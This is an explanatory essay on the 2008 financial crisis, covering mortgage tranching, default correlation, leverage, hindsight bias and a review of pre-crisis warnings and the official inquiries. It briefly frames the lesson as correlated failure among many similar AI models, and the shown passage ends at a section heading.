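# The 2008 financial crisis: ignored warnings, hidden correlated risk, and the lesson for many similar AI models

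## The 2008 crisis, mortgage securities, and what "ignored" and "hidden" mean

The financial crisis of 2008 was a breakdown of banks and credit markets in the United States and Europe. It began with losses on American home loans and turned, in September 2008, into a panic that ruined or nearly ruined many of the largest financial firms. People still disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen it. One account holds that some people did and warned of it, but others dismissed their warnings. The other holds that the most important risk was that mortgage securities would fail together, and that nobody could have seen this with the models and data of the time. The disagreement also matters for artificial intelligence, because many organisations rely on a few similar AI models, which may fail together if they share faults.

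### From the housing boom to September 2008

Weinberg recounts in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* that average American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, the sharpest rise on record. Over the same years, household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of GDP. A growing share of the lending was subprime, meaning it went to borrowers with weak or damaged credit records. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) report in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that new subprime loans grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when they made up 22 percent of all new mortgages.

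Rising house prices kept the losses small. Duca explains in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* that a borrower who fell behind could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value. Even a loan the borrower could never have repaid from income might therefore cost the lender nothing. As a result, the default records of those years showed little beyond how subprime loans performed while prices rose.

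Home sales slowed in late 2006. New Century Financial, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and in August investors became less willing to make short-term loans backed by pools of mortgages and other debts. The American economy entered a recession that December. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank in trouble over mortgage securities.

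The worst of the crisis came within ten days in September. On the 7th, the Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages and turned them into securities. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on the 15th. The next day, the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold guarantees on mortgage securities. Lending between banks froze, and Congress first voted down a $700 billion rescue programme, then passed it. Econlib, an online economics reference work, sets out this sequence of events. Output fell by 4.3 percent from peak to trough, and unemployment rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent.

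House prices fell by a little over a fifth between early 2007 and 2011, but even a loss that large does not explain why so many firms failed at once. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), who were members of the official inquiry, point out in their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, that Americans had lost more wealth than this before without causing a global banking crisis. They attribute the failures to big firms having borrowed heavily and all taken the same risk.

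### Pools, tranches and ratings

A lender can keep a home loan or sell it, and subprime lenders mostly sold theirs. The buyers pooled the loans and issued mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay their holders from the homeowners' repayments. In the simplest kind, every holder gets an equal share of those repayments, and the bond is about as good as the average loan in the pool.

A tranche is a slice of the pool's payments with a fixed place in the order of losses. The junior tranche takes losses first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are wiped out. Dividing the pool this way changes who bears the losses but not the pool's total risk. The senior tranche can be far safer than any single loan in the pool, so the issuer can sell it to investors who want very little risk.

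Those investors mostly relied on credit rating agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch), private firms that grade debt on a scale with AAA at the top. The upper part of the scale leaves little room for error, because the ten "investment grade" ratings cover yearly default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent in the historical figures that Fitch used. The agencies had built their skill by rating companies one at a time, which did not require them to judge whether two companies were likely to fail together. But the risk of a tranche depends mostly on how likely the loans behind it are to default together. Coval and colleagues report that about 60 percent of the world's structured products, the general name for securities of this sort, were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

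The lower tranches, with grades such as BBB or A, were harder to sell. Banks solved this with the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a security that pools bonds or loans and divides the payments into tranches. Many CDOs of the 2000s pooled tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which gave banks a buyer for the lower ones. One banker told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that they had "created the investor". By 2006, 55 percent of CDOs were built from other structured securities, up from 2.6 percent in 1998. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) notes that the top tranches of mortgage-backed securities did much better in the crisis than the top tranches of CDOs, although subprime loans backed both and the same investment banks had built them.

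### Two bonds

Coval and colleagues explain the mechanism with a two-bond example. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 percent chance of default. An issuer pools the bonds and issues two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim bears the first dollar of loss, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior claim bears the second dollar, so it defaults only if both bonds do.

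If the defaults are independent, the chance that both bonds default is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent, so the senior tranche is one-tenth as likely to fail as either bond. The junior tranche fails if at least one bond defaults, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19 percent. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 percent of the time, so the slicing has not made it any safer than either bond.

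Most real cases lie in between. Default correlation measures how much more often two debts fail together than they would if their failures were independent. With p for the chance that one bond defaults and p_DD for the chance that both do, the formula is:

default correlation = (p_DD − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The numerator is the excess of the joint default rate over the rate expected if defaults were independent, and the denominator scales it so that perfect correlation equals 1. With p at 10 percent, the chance that both bonds default is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation, so it rises from 1 percent at zero correlation to 10 percent at perfect correlation.

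| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Every row adds up to 20 percent because correlation doesn't change the average loss on the pool. It shifts some of that loss from the junior holder to the senior one. Someone who forecast the average default rate perfectly could therefore still be badly wrong about the senior tranche. If the buyer expected zero correlation and the actual figure is 0.1, the senior tranche is nearly twice as likely to fail as the buyer thought, while the junior tranche is slightly safer.

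A mistake about correlation matters more in a bigger pool. If three such bonds fail independently and the pool is split into three tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1 percent of the time, the middle one 2.8 percent and the bottom one 27.1 percent. Two-thirds of the money is then in tranches that look safer than any of the bonds. If the bonds are perfectly correlated, all three tranches fail 10 percent of the time, so the top one is a hundred times riskier than it seemed. Banks also built CDO-squareds, which are CDOs made from the tranches of other CDOs, so any error about correlation went through the same process twice.

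Homeowners default together when the same shock hits them all. A job loss in one Nevada household doesn't affect a household in Florida, but a nationwide fall in house prices affects both. Many investors assumed that prices in different regions were largely uncorrelated, which Hennessey and colleagues list as one of three bad assumptions about American house prices.

### Borrowed money and shared holdings

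Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. It is usually measured as the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital. According to *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a study by Congress's auditors at GAO, the ratio for five big Wall Street investment banks taken together rose from 22.5 in 2002 to 30.5 in 2007. At 30.5 to 1, a fall of about 3.3 percent in asset values uses up all the capital.

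The leverage ratio was a poor warning sign. It treats every asset as equally risky and leaves out whatever a firm keeps off its balance sheet. Leverage alone also would not have singled out 2007, because the ratio was already 28.6 in 1998 and, for five large commercial banks, stayed near 13 from 2002 to 2007.

The danger came from leverage combined with shared exposure, where many firms hold the same risk and one shock hits them all. Hennessey and colleagues distinguish this from contagion, where one firm's collapse causes losses at the firms that had lent to it or traded with it. After a common shock, firms that have no dealings with one another fail at about the same time because they made the same bet. The arithmetic of the two bonds also applies to banks. A financial system that looks safe because it has many separate firms is much less safe if their failures are correlated.

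### Three questions inside one dispute

The majority of the official inquiry concluded that people in charge had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. Duca describes the risk as "off the radar screen", because many of the available measures of loan quality came from prime mortgages, the ordinary loans to borrowers with good credit, and the new products were different. The two accounts largely answer different questions, so their apparent disagreement is easier to settle one question at a time.

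The boom in credit and house prices was visible in figures that official agencies published. It is uncertain whether someone reading those figures at the time could have told a dangerous boom from a harmless one. Hennessey and colleagues repeat the conventional wisdom that a bubble is hard to spot from the inside, and add that economists disagreed about what had caused this one even after it burst.

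Another part is whether anyone could measure how likely the securities were to fail together. Besides house prices, that requires records of defaults, preferably from a period when prices fell, and a method for using those records to estimate the chance of joint failure.

Anyone with access to the firms' books and a reason to compare them could have found out which firms carried the same risk, without a forecast or a theory of bubbles.

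A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A person could be right that houses cost too much without knowing which banks owned the senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly found that there was at least a debate about a housing bubble, but that senior officials did not recognise that its bursting could threaten the whole financial system.

### What counts as ignored, and what counts as hidden

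A warning should count as ignored only if four things are true. First, it specified what would fail, and by when or under what conditions, so that events could have proved it wrong. Second, it was credible at the time, based on evidence others could check, and not merely correct in the end. Third, it reached someone able to act. Fourth, that person neither acted in proportion to the warning nor seriously answered its evidence. A regulator who investigated a warning, found the evidence weak and explained why may have made a bad mistake, but did not ignore it.

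A warning has to be specific because of false alarms, which are warnings that are not followed by the predicted event within the stated period. Anyone who predicts a crash every year will be right in the year one happens. An official who acted on all such predictions would have stopped a lot of harmless lending, and any judgement of the officials who did not act should take that lost lending into account.

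A risk counts as hidden if nobody could have worked it out at reasonable cost from the data and methods then available. People can disagree about what cost is reasonable. A bank with billions at stake can afford research that a small pension fund cannot, and a regulator can demand records that no investor could buy, so the same risk may be hidden from one party but not another. It is hard to say that the housing risk inside individual firms was hidden from those that missed it, because other firms worked out theirs. Hennessey and colleagues report that a number of firms could not easily add up their own exposure across departments, while firms that knew their total managed to sell or hedge before the market had fallen too far.

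Another possibility fits neither description. A quantity may be impossible to measure even though it is obvious that nobody has measured it. The default correlation of subprime mortgages seems to be an example. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the record of defaults was short, and Coval and colleagues judge that the room for error in estimating the correlation was significant. Weinberg notes that large nationwide falls in house prices were also rare in the American data. Anyone could have seen before the crash that the record of defaults was short.

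Suppose that in the two-bond example, the correlation is known only to lie between 0 and 0.5. The senior tranche then fails between 1 and 5.5 percent of the time, and the evidence is too weak to justify a single precise grade. A buyer in that position can still ask for a higher return, hold more capital against the tranche or buy less of it. If this is the right description of 2008, the failure lay in treating a guess as a measurement, and calling the risk hidden lets people off too lightly. However, Coval and colleagues were writing in 2008, when the losses were already plain. The data were thin before the crisis, but only documents from those years can show whether people in the market knew this and thought it important.

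### Hindsight

Everyone who now judges whether warnings were ignored or risks were hidden knows that the crisis happened, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people show this bias when they do not realise how much seeing the event has changed their view of the world.

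The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group was told no outcome. For the other groups, the account ended with a sentence that stated one of the four outcomes as fact, in most cases falsely. Stating an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Among English-speaking students, those told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, and those told the British had won put it at 57.2 percent.

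The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered, which is perhaps more troubling for anyone reading old memos about mortgages. One line in the account said the British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

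Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results, so the size of the bias is less certain than the original figures suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists failures from 2024 and 2025, but both added questions about depression, and they may be two reports of the same experiment.

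Hindsight bias makes people more likely to conclude that warnings were ignored before the 2008 crisis. A 2005 memo about careless lending now reads like prophecy, and nobody has a reason to reread the memos about dangers that never arrived. The bias also makes bad luck look like bad judgement, although a bond with a 10 percent chance of default does default one time in ten. Foote and colleagues make a similar point when they call the decisions of borrowers and investors bad only "ex post" (after the fact). They argue that the decisions were logical given what those people believed about house prices. But those who ran the failed firms have every reason to say that no one could have known. Neither side's memories are worth much as evidence. Forecasts, internal papers and trades dated before the crash are better evidence, provided that whoever collects them also counts the warnings that came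 to nothing.

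## Documents: the warnings made before 2007 and how they were received

Several respected people warned of trouble in American finance years before the first subprime lenders failed, and their warnings survive in papers, speeches and meeting transcripts. In some cases the reply also survives, so readers can check whether officials ignored the warning or considered it and disagreed.

### Rajan and Kohn at Jackson Hole

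The fullest exchange took place on 27 August 2005 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's conference looked back on the career of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after eighteen years as head of the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke about the dangers of modern finance. He began the speech, which the IMF published under the heading *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own.

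The written version, Rajan (2005), *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, accepts that modern finance had made the world much better off, then examines how it changed the pay of people who manage money. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s drew largely fixed salaries, and depositors might run from a bank that lent badly, so managers had little to gain from risk and a lot to lose. The fund managers who later took over much of this business earned more when they beat their rivals. Investors also rushed into funds after good years and left more slowly after bad ones. Because fees depend on the size of the fund, a good year raised a manager's pay more than an equally bad year cut it.

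A manager on such terms can do well by taking tail risk, which means accepting a small chance of a very large loss in exchange for steady income the rest of the time. For example, a manager who sells guarantees against company defaults collects premiums every year and looks skilful until a company defaults. Rajan cited a group of hedge funds (private investment funds that often borrow heavily) whose returns followed this pattern. Between 1990 and 1997, their average loss in the worst month was 2.58 percent. They lost 6.45 percent in September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and 6.09 percent in October.

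Managers also had a reason to hold the same assets as their rivals, because investors forgive a loss that everyone else has suffered too. Rajan thought that herding and taking tail risks were dangerous in combination. Herding pushes prices away from what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden large fall more likely, and such a fall turns tail risks into losses. He thought banks would not stop this, because they earned money by creating whatever assets were in demand. In housing, for example, they would supply even risky "interest-only" mortgages.

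Rajan came close to describing the problem of the senior tranche when he discussed firms that believed they had hedged their positions. He cited research on the 1998 crisis which found that correlations of zero or less in normal times "can turn overnight to one". In the two-bond example, a jump from zero to one raises the senior tranche's chance of failure from 1 percent to 10 percent. In separate footnotes, he added that insurers and pension funds carried much of their exposure through senior tranches and that buyers of CDOs relied on corporate bond ratings that might mislead them.

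Rajan did not estimate how often mortgages or mortgage securities would default together, and many of his examples concerned company debt, hedge funds and emerging markets. In a footnote, he repeated a reassuring argument about pooled loans, that sellers who return to the market repeatedly have enough reason to stay honest. He saw a greater but "still small" probability of a catastrophic meltdown, gave no date and asked for more study.

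Donald Kohn, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, answered the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new technology, in a stable economy, generally make people better off. He argued that new instruments let firms spread their risks, which made each firm sturdier and helped the system absorb larger shocks. In his view, the whole system had not necessarily become more fragile, even though some investors might be taking bigger gambles.

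As evidence, Kohn pointed out that credit kept flowing between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices fell steeply and defaults rose. He would have expected more herding to make asset prices more volatile, but their volatility had shown no clear upward trend over twenty-five years. Japan had suffered more from financial trouble in the previous fifteen years than any other industrial economy, and it still relied on the kind of bank lending he thought Rajan preferred. Kohn also doubted that pay was a problem, because most fund managers worked for institutions with long-term reputations to protect. He conceded that markets could become complacent.

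Calm markets could not settle the disagreement, because they were to be expected even if Rajan was right that tail risk produces calm until disaster arrives. The large shocks of 2001 to 2003 were a better test, but they involved falling shares and failing companies while house prices were still rising. They therefore gave little indication of what a fall in house prices would do.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, was harsher in the discussion and called the paper's premise slightly Luddite. Still, the Fed did not ignore Rajan. He thanks Kohn in the published paper for comments on an earlier draft, and Kohn responded to its main arguments with evidence. Rajan was credible and had the right audience, but he did not specify what would fail or when, and Kohn's response turned out to be mistaken.

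### Borio and White on credit booms

Claudio Borio and William White had given a different warning at the same conference two years earlier, in August 2003. They worked at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), they asked why banking crises had become more frequent since the 1980s even though central banks had largely beaten inflation.

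Borio and White argued that an economy can have too much "elasticity", meaning room for credit and asset prices to build up over years without anything inside the system to stop them. Freer financial markets increase that room, as does a central bank that raises interest rates only when inflation threatens, because a credit boom can run for a long time while consumer prices stay steady. Borio and White wanted central banks and bank supervisors to work together more closely, and they wanted interest-rate policy to respond to more than near-term inflation.

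Borio and White supported the argument by comparing countries. Asset prices in the industrial world had gone through two large cycles since the 1970s and were in a third, and credit had tended to rise and fall with them. Japan, the Nordic countries and several East Asian economies had all grown rapidly and fairly steadily for long periods before their banking crises. Kohn's reply to Rajan counted two decades of steadier growth as a sign that the system had become more resilient, but these countries had also grown steadily just before their crises.

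Borio and White acknowledged that they had not fully tested their thesis and said only that it was reasonable and deserved further study. They described conditions under which a crisis becomes more likely, but a central banker who accepted their whole argument would still not have known whether to expect one in America in 2004, in 2008 or at all.

Balzli and Schiessl (2009), in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, a profile of White in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, report that central bankers preferred to listen to Greenspan. The profile appeared after the crash, when White's reputation was at its height. Kohn's comments from 2005 are better evidence of what central bankers thought at the time. They address a related worry, that low interest rates and the Fed's quick response to market falls had led investors to expect too little risk. Kohn answered that the Fed had cut rates to encourage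 risk-taking when private investors were pulling back. He argued that if Fed policy did make the economy steadier, risks were lower and asset prices ought to reflect that. He thought that giving up the best outcome for the economy to make investors more nervous would do harm.

This objection has merit, because a central bank that raises rates against a boom slows the economy at once to protect against a crisis that might never come. Crisis statistics are needed to judge whether the figures on credit and house prices were reliable enough to justify slowing the economy.

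### Warnings about bad loans

Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor from 1997 to 2005, was worried about how subprime lenders treated borrowers. In about 2000 he privately urged the Fed chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the consumer-lending companies owned by large banking groups. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full Board. Greenspan later said that the examinations would have taken a lot of work, with uncertain benefit, and might have given borrowers false confidence in the lenders. Both men gave their accounts in 2007, when subprime lenders were already failing, so the details depend on their memories. Gramlich's proposal was about the abuse of borrowers, not a threat to the banking system.

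Housing lawyers and consumer advocates warned Fed officials in meetings, and the Fed kept transcripts. *Housing advocates forecasted the 2008 financial crisis, they said they were ignored* (Zahn, 2023), an ABC News article, quotes several of them. In 2004 Ruhi Maker, a housing lawyer in Rochester, New York, told the officials that faulty home loans could lead to a collapse with "enormous economic impact". She said investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, were behind the loans. She also said that skipping the proper checks on loans was profitable at the time, and she asked for stronger regulation of the banks.

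Others gave similar warnings after her. At a 2006 meeting with the Fed, Alan White, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia (not to be confused with William White), spoke of a "huge increase in foreclosures" and doubted that the capital markets understood the risk. Carolyn Carter asked the Fed at the same meeting to prohibit abusive mortgage practices. By 2007 Stella Adams, who ran a fair housing centre in North Carolina, had compared the advocates to canaries in a coal mine and complained that the miners had gone in after the canary died. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan in 2006, attended some of these meetings.

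Maker's warning named two firms, while Rajan's and Borio and White's named none. Both firms collapsed or needed rescue in 2008. Still, an official in 2004 had some reason to doubt the warning. Lawyers who defend people against foreclosure mostly meet borrowers whose loans have gone wrong, so their cases cannot show what share of all loans is bad. National default records also looked mild at the time because house prices were rising. But the Fed could have collected the missing figures by examining the lenders, as Gramlich had proposed.

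A 1994 law had also given the Fed the power to ban unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, but the Fed did not use it to issue broad rules on subprime loans until July 2008. Before then, it joined other regulators in issuing guidance, including guidance on interest-only and similar loans in the autumn of 2006. The advocates told Zahn that they had felt ignored. "Ignored" describes their warning better than any other considered here, because they reported a specific abuse to officials with the power to stop it, and binding rules came only after the market had collapsed.

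Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage companies, wrote to his executives on 1 September 2004 that loan quality was clearly deteriorating at Countrywide and elsewhere. National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report* (2011), a trade magazine's account of the official inquiry, quotes the letter, in which he feared that a bump in the road could have "catastrophic consequences". Countrywide went on making risky loans for more than two years, even though the warning came from its own head.

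### Shiller on house prices and Born on derivatives

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, gave the best-known warning about house prices. For the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, he assembled a series of American house prices going back to 1890, found no earlier boom like the one then under way, and warned that prices might fall for years. In June 2005, Greenspan told Congress that he saw "froth" in some local markets but thought a national bubble unlikely.

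Shiller had been less alarmed two years earlier. He and the economist Karl Case had studied house prices closely and were suspicious of the boom, but in a 2003 paper they judged a nationwide fall in real house prices unlikely. They expected prices to fall at different times in different cities, which would soften the effect on the economy. A similar assumption made senior tranches look safe.

Brooksley Born's earlier warning had little to do with housing. Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates trading in futures and some other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). In May 1998 the agency published a paper in which it asked whether privately negotiated derivatives needed new rules. Born told Congress that traders could build up positions large enough to threaten the economy without any federal agency knowing. Greenspan, Treasury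 Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, publicly objected on the day the paper came out. They said they had grave concerns about its possible consequences, and they feared, among other things, that it would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. Congress barred the agency from acting for several months, and a 2000 law put most such derivatives outside its authority.

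Born argued in 1998 that regulators lacked the records they would need to find a dangerous concentration. She could not have had mortgage CDOs in mind, because hardly any of the relevant contracts existed then. Ten years later, AIG needed a rescue because of the guarantees it had sold through derivatives of this kind.

| Who and when | Danger named | Audience | Reply | What it warned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
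| Born, 1998 | Large derivatives positions hidden from regulators | Congress and other regulators | Three senior officials objected; Congress blocked new rules | Neither |
| Gramlich, about 2000 | Abusive loans by lenders that the Fed did not examine | Greenspan | Greenspan opposed examinations | Neither |
| Borio and White, 2003 | Credit and asset prices building up under low inflation | Central bankers | Kohn defended existing policy in 2005 | The boom |
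| Maker, 2004 | Faulty home loans bringing down investment banks | Fed officials | Guidance in 2006, broad binding rules in 2008 | The boom |
| Mozilo, 2004 | Falling loan standards at Countrywide and its rivals | Countrywide executives | The company kept making risky loans | The boom |
| Shiller, 2005 | House prices far outside the historical record | The public | Greenspan saw only local "froth" | The boom |
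| Rajan, 2005 | Hidden tail risk, herding, and correlations that jump in a crisis | Central bankers | Kohn argued that spreading risk had made the system safer | Joint failure, in general terms |

Only Rajan discussed correlations that rise suddenly, and none of the seven estimated how likely mortgage securities were to fail together. The documents therefore support the claim that officials dismissed warnings about the boom and bad lending, but they give much less support to the claim that officials refused to listen to someone who had explained the danger in the senior tranches.

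### Why two studies disagree about the warnings

Scholars who searched the record systematically have reached opposite conclusions. Kaivanto's *Warnings Unheeded* counts only warnings that were direct, explicit, credible and documented, and finds at least 24 between 2000 and April 2007. The number is higher if it includes private messages, such as those of hedge funds that were buying credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a security defaults) on mortgage securities. Kaivanto accepts that a collective failure of imagination may explain why people missed some danger signs, but argues that it doesn't excuse missing warnings this plain.

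The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell examined the accusation that people in charge should have seen the crisis coming. They set five conditions that would have to hold for the accusation to be fair, and looked mainly at the United States and the United Kingdom between 2004 and mid-2007. McConnell (2014), in *Failures to Anticipate the Global Financial Crisis*, reports that none of the five held to any significant degree.

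| Condition | What they found |
|---|---|
| Clear signals from credible sources | Profits, inflation and bank capital looked healthy; the few signals of risk often came from risk managers with a name for pessimism |
| A threat important enough to justify early action | Governments saw war and terrorism as the main dangers |
| Institutions able to pass the signals on | Oversight was fragmented, and nobody put the signals together |
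| More to gain from acting than from waiting | High returns made it very hard to restrain banks |
| Decision-makers with a pathological attitude to evidence of failure | Officials expected markets to correct themselves |

The two sets of criteria measure different things. All four of Kaivanto's criteria describe the warning itself, so a document that meets them counts even if nobody with power read it. Four of the five conditions in the other study concern the people and institutions that receive the warning. A memo could meet all of Kaivanto's criteria and go to an agency that had no authority over banks, and both studies would be right about it. Twenty-four warnings in a little over seven years is also only about one every three or four months, so an official could have missed most of them among the daily good news.

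The studies do conflict on the first condition. McConnell, replying to readers of his article, wrote that he and Hindmoor had found no warning signs "of any significance", and that predictions of crisis are so routine in every field that they lose their force. This is hard to reconcile with Rajan's paper. Rajan was the IMF's chief economist, a credible source by any ordinary measure, and he was speaking to the world's leading central bankers. The healthy profits and steady inflation that their study treats as reassuring are also weak evidence of safety, since Borio and White had explained in 2003 why a dangerous boom can show both.

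Other conditions are very hard to meet. Few officials have a pathological attitude to evidence, and a regulator can be negligent without one. For the fourth condition, McConnell quotes Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the crisis, who said afterwards that restraining the banks would have been a "massively difficult task". That may well be true, but the condition concerns whether action would have been worthwhile, not how hard it would have been. King also had a stake in the answer. One reader, Jonathan Oates, objected that the five conditions leave room for wilful blindness, and noted that some bankers were betting against assets they recommended to their clients.

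McConnell's own explanation partly supports the critics. He and Hindmoor blame a widespread faith in efficient markets, which "filtered out warning signs or interpreted them as acceptable risks". If they are right, there were warnings and officials disregarded them, but for reasons that nearly everyone around them shared, so the dispute with Kaivanto is partly about blame. *Who Saw it Coming?*, a companion study by the same two scholars, examines the British case in more detail. Britain had its own regulators and banks and was also caught unprepared, which suggests that the failure did not depend on a few people at the Fed.

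Kaivanto's count has a weakness that stricter criteria cannot fix. Anyone who looks for warnings of the 2008 crisis after it happened will find the ones that came true. Suppose that experts as credible as these 24 had issued another 24 warnings over the same years about disasters that never happened. An official who heard a warning would then have had an even chance of hearing a correct one. With 2,400 false warnings, the chance would have been about one in a hundred, and ignoring them would have been sensible. Kaivanto's count would be 24 in both cases, so it cannot show whether ignoring the warnings was reasonable.

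Lists of this kind also tend to include forecasts that came years early. *Two Timelines for the Global Financial Collapse*, a collection from the Polish website Obserwator Finansowy, includes two from 2003 that look impressive now. The economist Jakob Brøchner Madsen expected the worst recession since the Second World War, and Ann Pettifor, a British writer on debt, predicted that the next great debt crisis would probably be in America. Anyone who had sold their house or closed their bank's mortgage business after reading these forecasts would have waited about four years for the trouble to start.

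In Project Syndicate's *The New Risks in Risk Regulation*, Howard Davies, who took over bank supervision at the Bank of England in 1995, describes an incentive for regulators to issue warnings. They believe that an occasional dark warning does them little harm and lets them say "We told you so" if something goes wrong. Listeners learn little from a warning issued for that reason, and they can't distinguish it from a sincere one.

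### The official inquiries

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of public hearings and reviewed millions of pages of documents, according to National Mortgage Professional. In January 2011, its majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed, among other things, the Fed's failure to stop toxic mortgages, reckless management at financial firms, and policymakers who did not fully understand the system they oversaw. Phil Angelides, the chairman, said that the greatest tragedy would be to accept that "no one could have seen this coming".

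The majority had better evidence that the crisis was avoidable than that it was foreseeable. A rule requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could repay would have prevented many of the worst loans. The Fed could have imposed that rule to protect borrowers, as Gramlich and the advocates wanted, even if no one had foreseen what would happen to CDOs or Lehman Brothers.

Four of the ten commissioners refused to sign the majority's report. Hennessey and two colleagues argued in a joint dissent that the majority's case for tighter American rules failed to account for the credit booms and bank failures in European countries with different regulators and laws. Peter Wallison, who dissented alone, blamed government housing policy for pushing lenders into risky mortgages. He estimated that 27 million loans, about half of all American mortgages, were subprime or otherwise risky, and argued that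 poor disclosure had kept the true number from investors and officials. If Wallison was right, an important part of the danger was hidden, but an agency could have looked for it in lenders' files.

Representative Patrick McHenry, a Republican, said that three opinions from ten commissioners cast doubt on the majority's objectivity. Democrats had appointed all six members of the majority, and Republicans had appointed all four dissenters. The documents and testimony the Commission published are useful whichever side one takes, but only the majority concluded that the crisis was "avoidable".

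At about the same time, the IMF's evaluation office, which reviews the organisation's work independently of its management, published a report on the years 2004 to 2007. It found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and that its main message had been optimistic until the crisis began. The IMF had focused much of its attention on global trade imbalances and the chance of a disorderly fall in the dollar. Credible economists had seriously warned of such a fall, but the dollar rose in the panic of 2008. Collections of predictions from before the crisis seldom include this failed warning.

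According to the IMF's evaluation office, Rajan's speech did not change the IMF's work programme or its leading publications. In its April 2006 report on financial stability, eight months after Jackson Hole, the IMF said that spreading credit risk among more investors had helped make the system more resilient, which was Kohn's position. The evaluation office blamed groupthink, departments that did not share what they knew, and a general belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Some staff also felt that disagreeing with the prevailing view could hurt their careers.

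### Inside the Federal Reserve

The Fed publishes the transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, so outsiders can now read what its leaders said about housing before the crisis. In June 2005 the rate-setting committee heard a series of staff presentations on house prices, and the presenters disagreed about whether prices had risen too far.

The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz studied these transcripts in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017). They found that committee members tended to interpret worrying facts favourably or treat them as minor exceptions. The sociologists attribute this to the committee's reliance on macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, employment and inflation. In that framework, a fall in house prices matters because households feel poorer and builders build less. Both effects could be estimated and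 looked manageable. The framework offered little insight into the securities that banks had made from the mortgages, or into which firms held them.

Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay (2015), who also studied the transcripts, put more weight on the Fed's recent successes. The Fed had cut interest rates after the share-price crash of 2000 and 2001, and the recession that followed was mild, so its leaders were confident that they could limit the damage from a housing bust as well. Kohn made a similar argument at Jackson Hole, where he cited the same years as evidence that the system was resilient.

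The researchers in both studies knew that a crisis had followed, so they may have judged some readings of the evidence too favourable when the evidence was simply unclear at the time. But the Fed's public statements support the studies' findings. In May 2007, a month after New Century's bankruptcy, Bernanke said he did not expect problems in subprime lending to spread significantly to the rest of the economy or to the financial system. He was discounting a link from home loans through mortgage securities to the investment banks, which Maker had described to Fed officials in 2004 at a meeting about consumer protection.

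## Crisis statistics: whether credit and house price data gave a usable signal

Lists of famous warnings leave out false alarms. Economists can count them by applying the same rule to many countries in every year over several decades, whether or not a crisis followed. Their results bear on a defence that officials have offered since 2008. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the crisis, as writing that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary at the time, has said much the same.

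### How an early-warning study works

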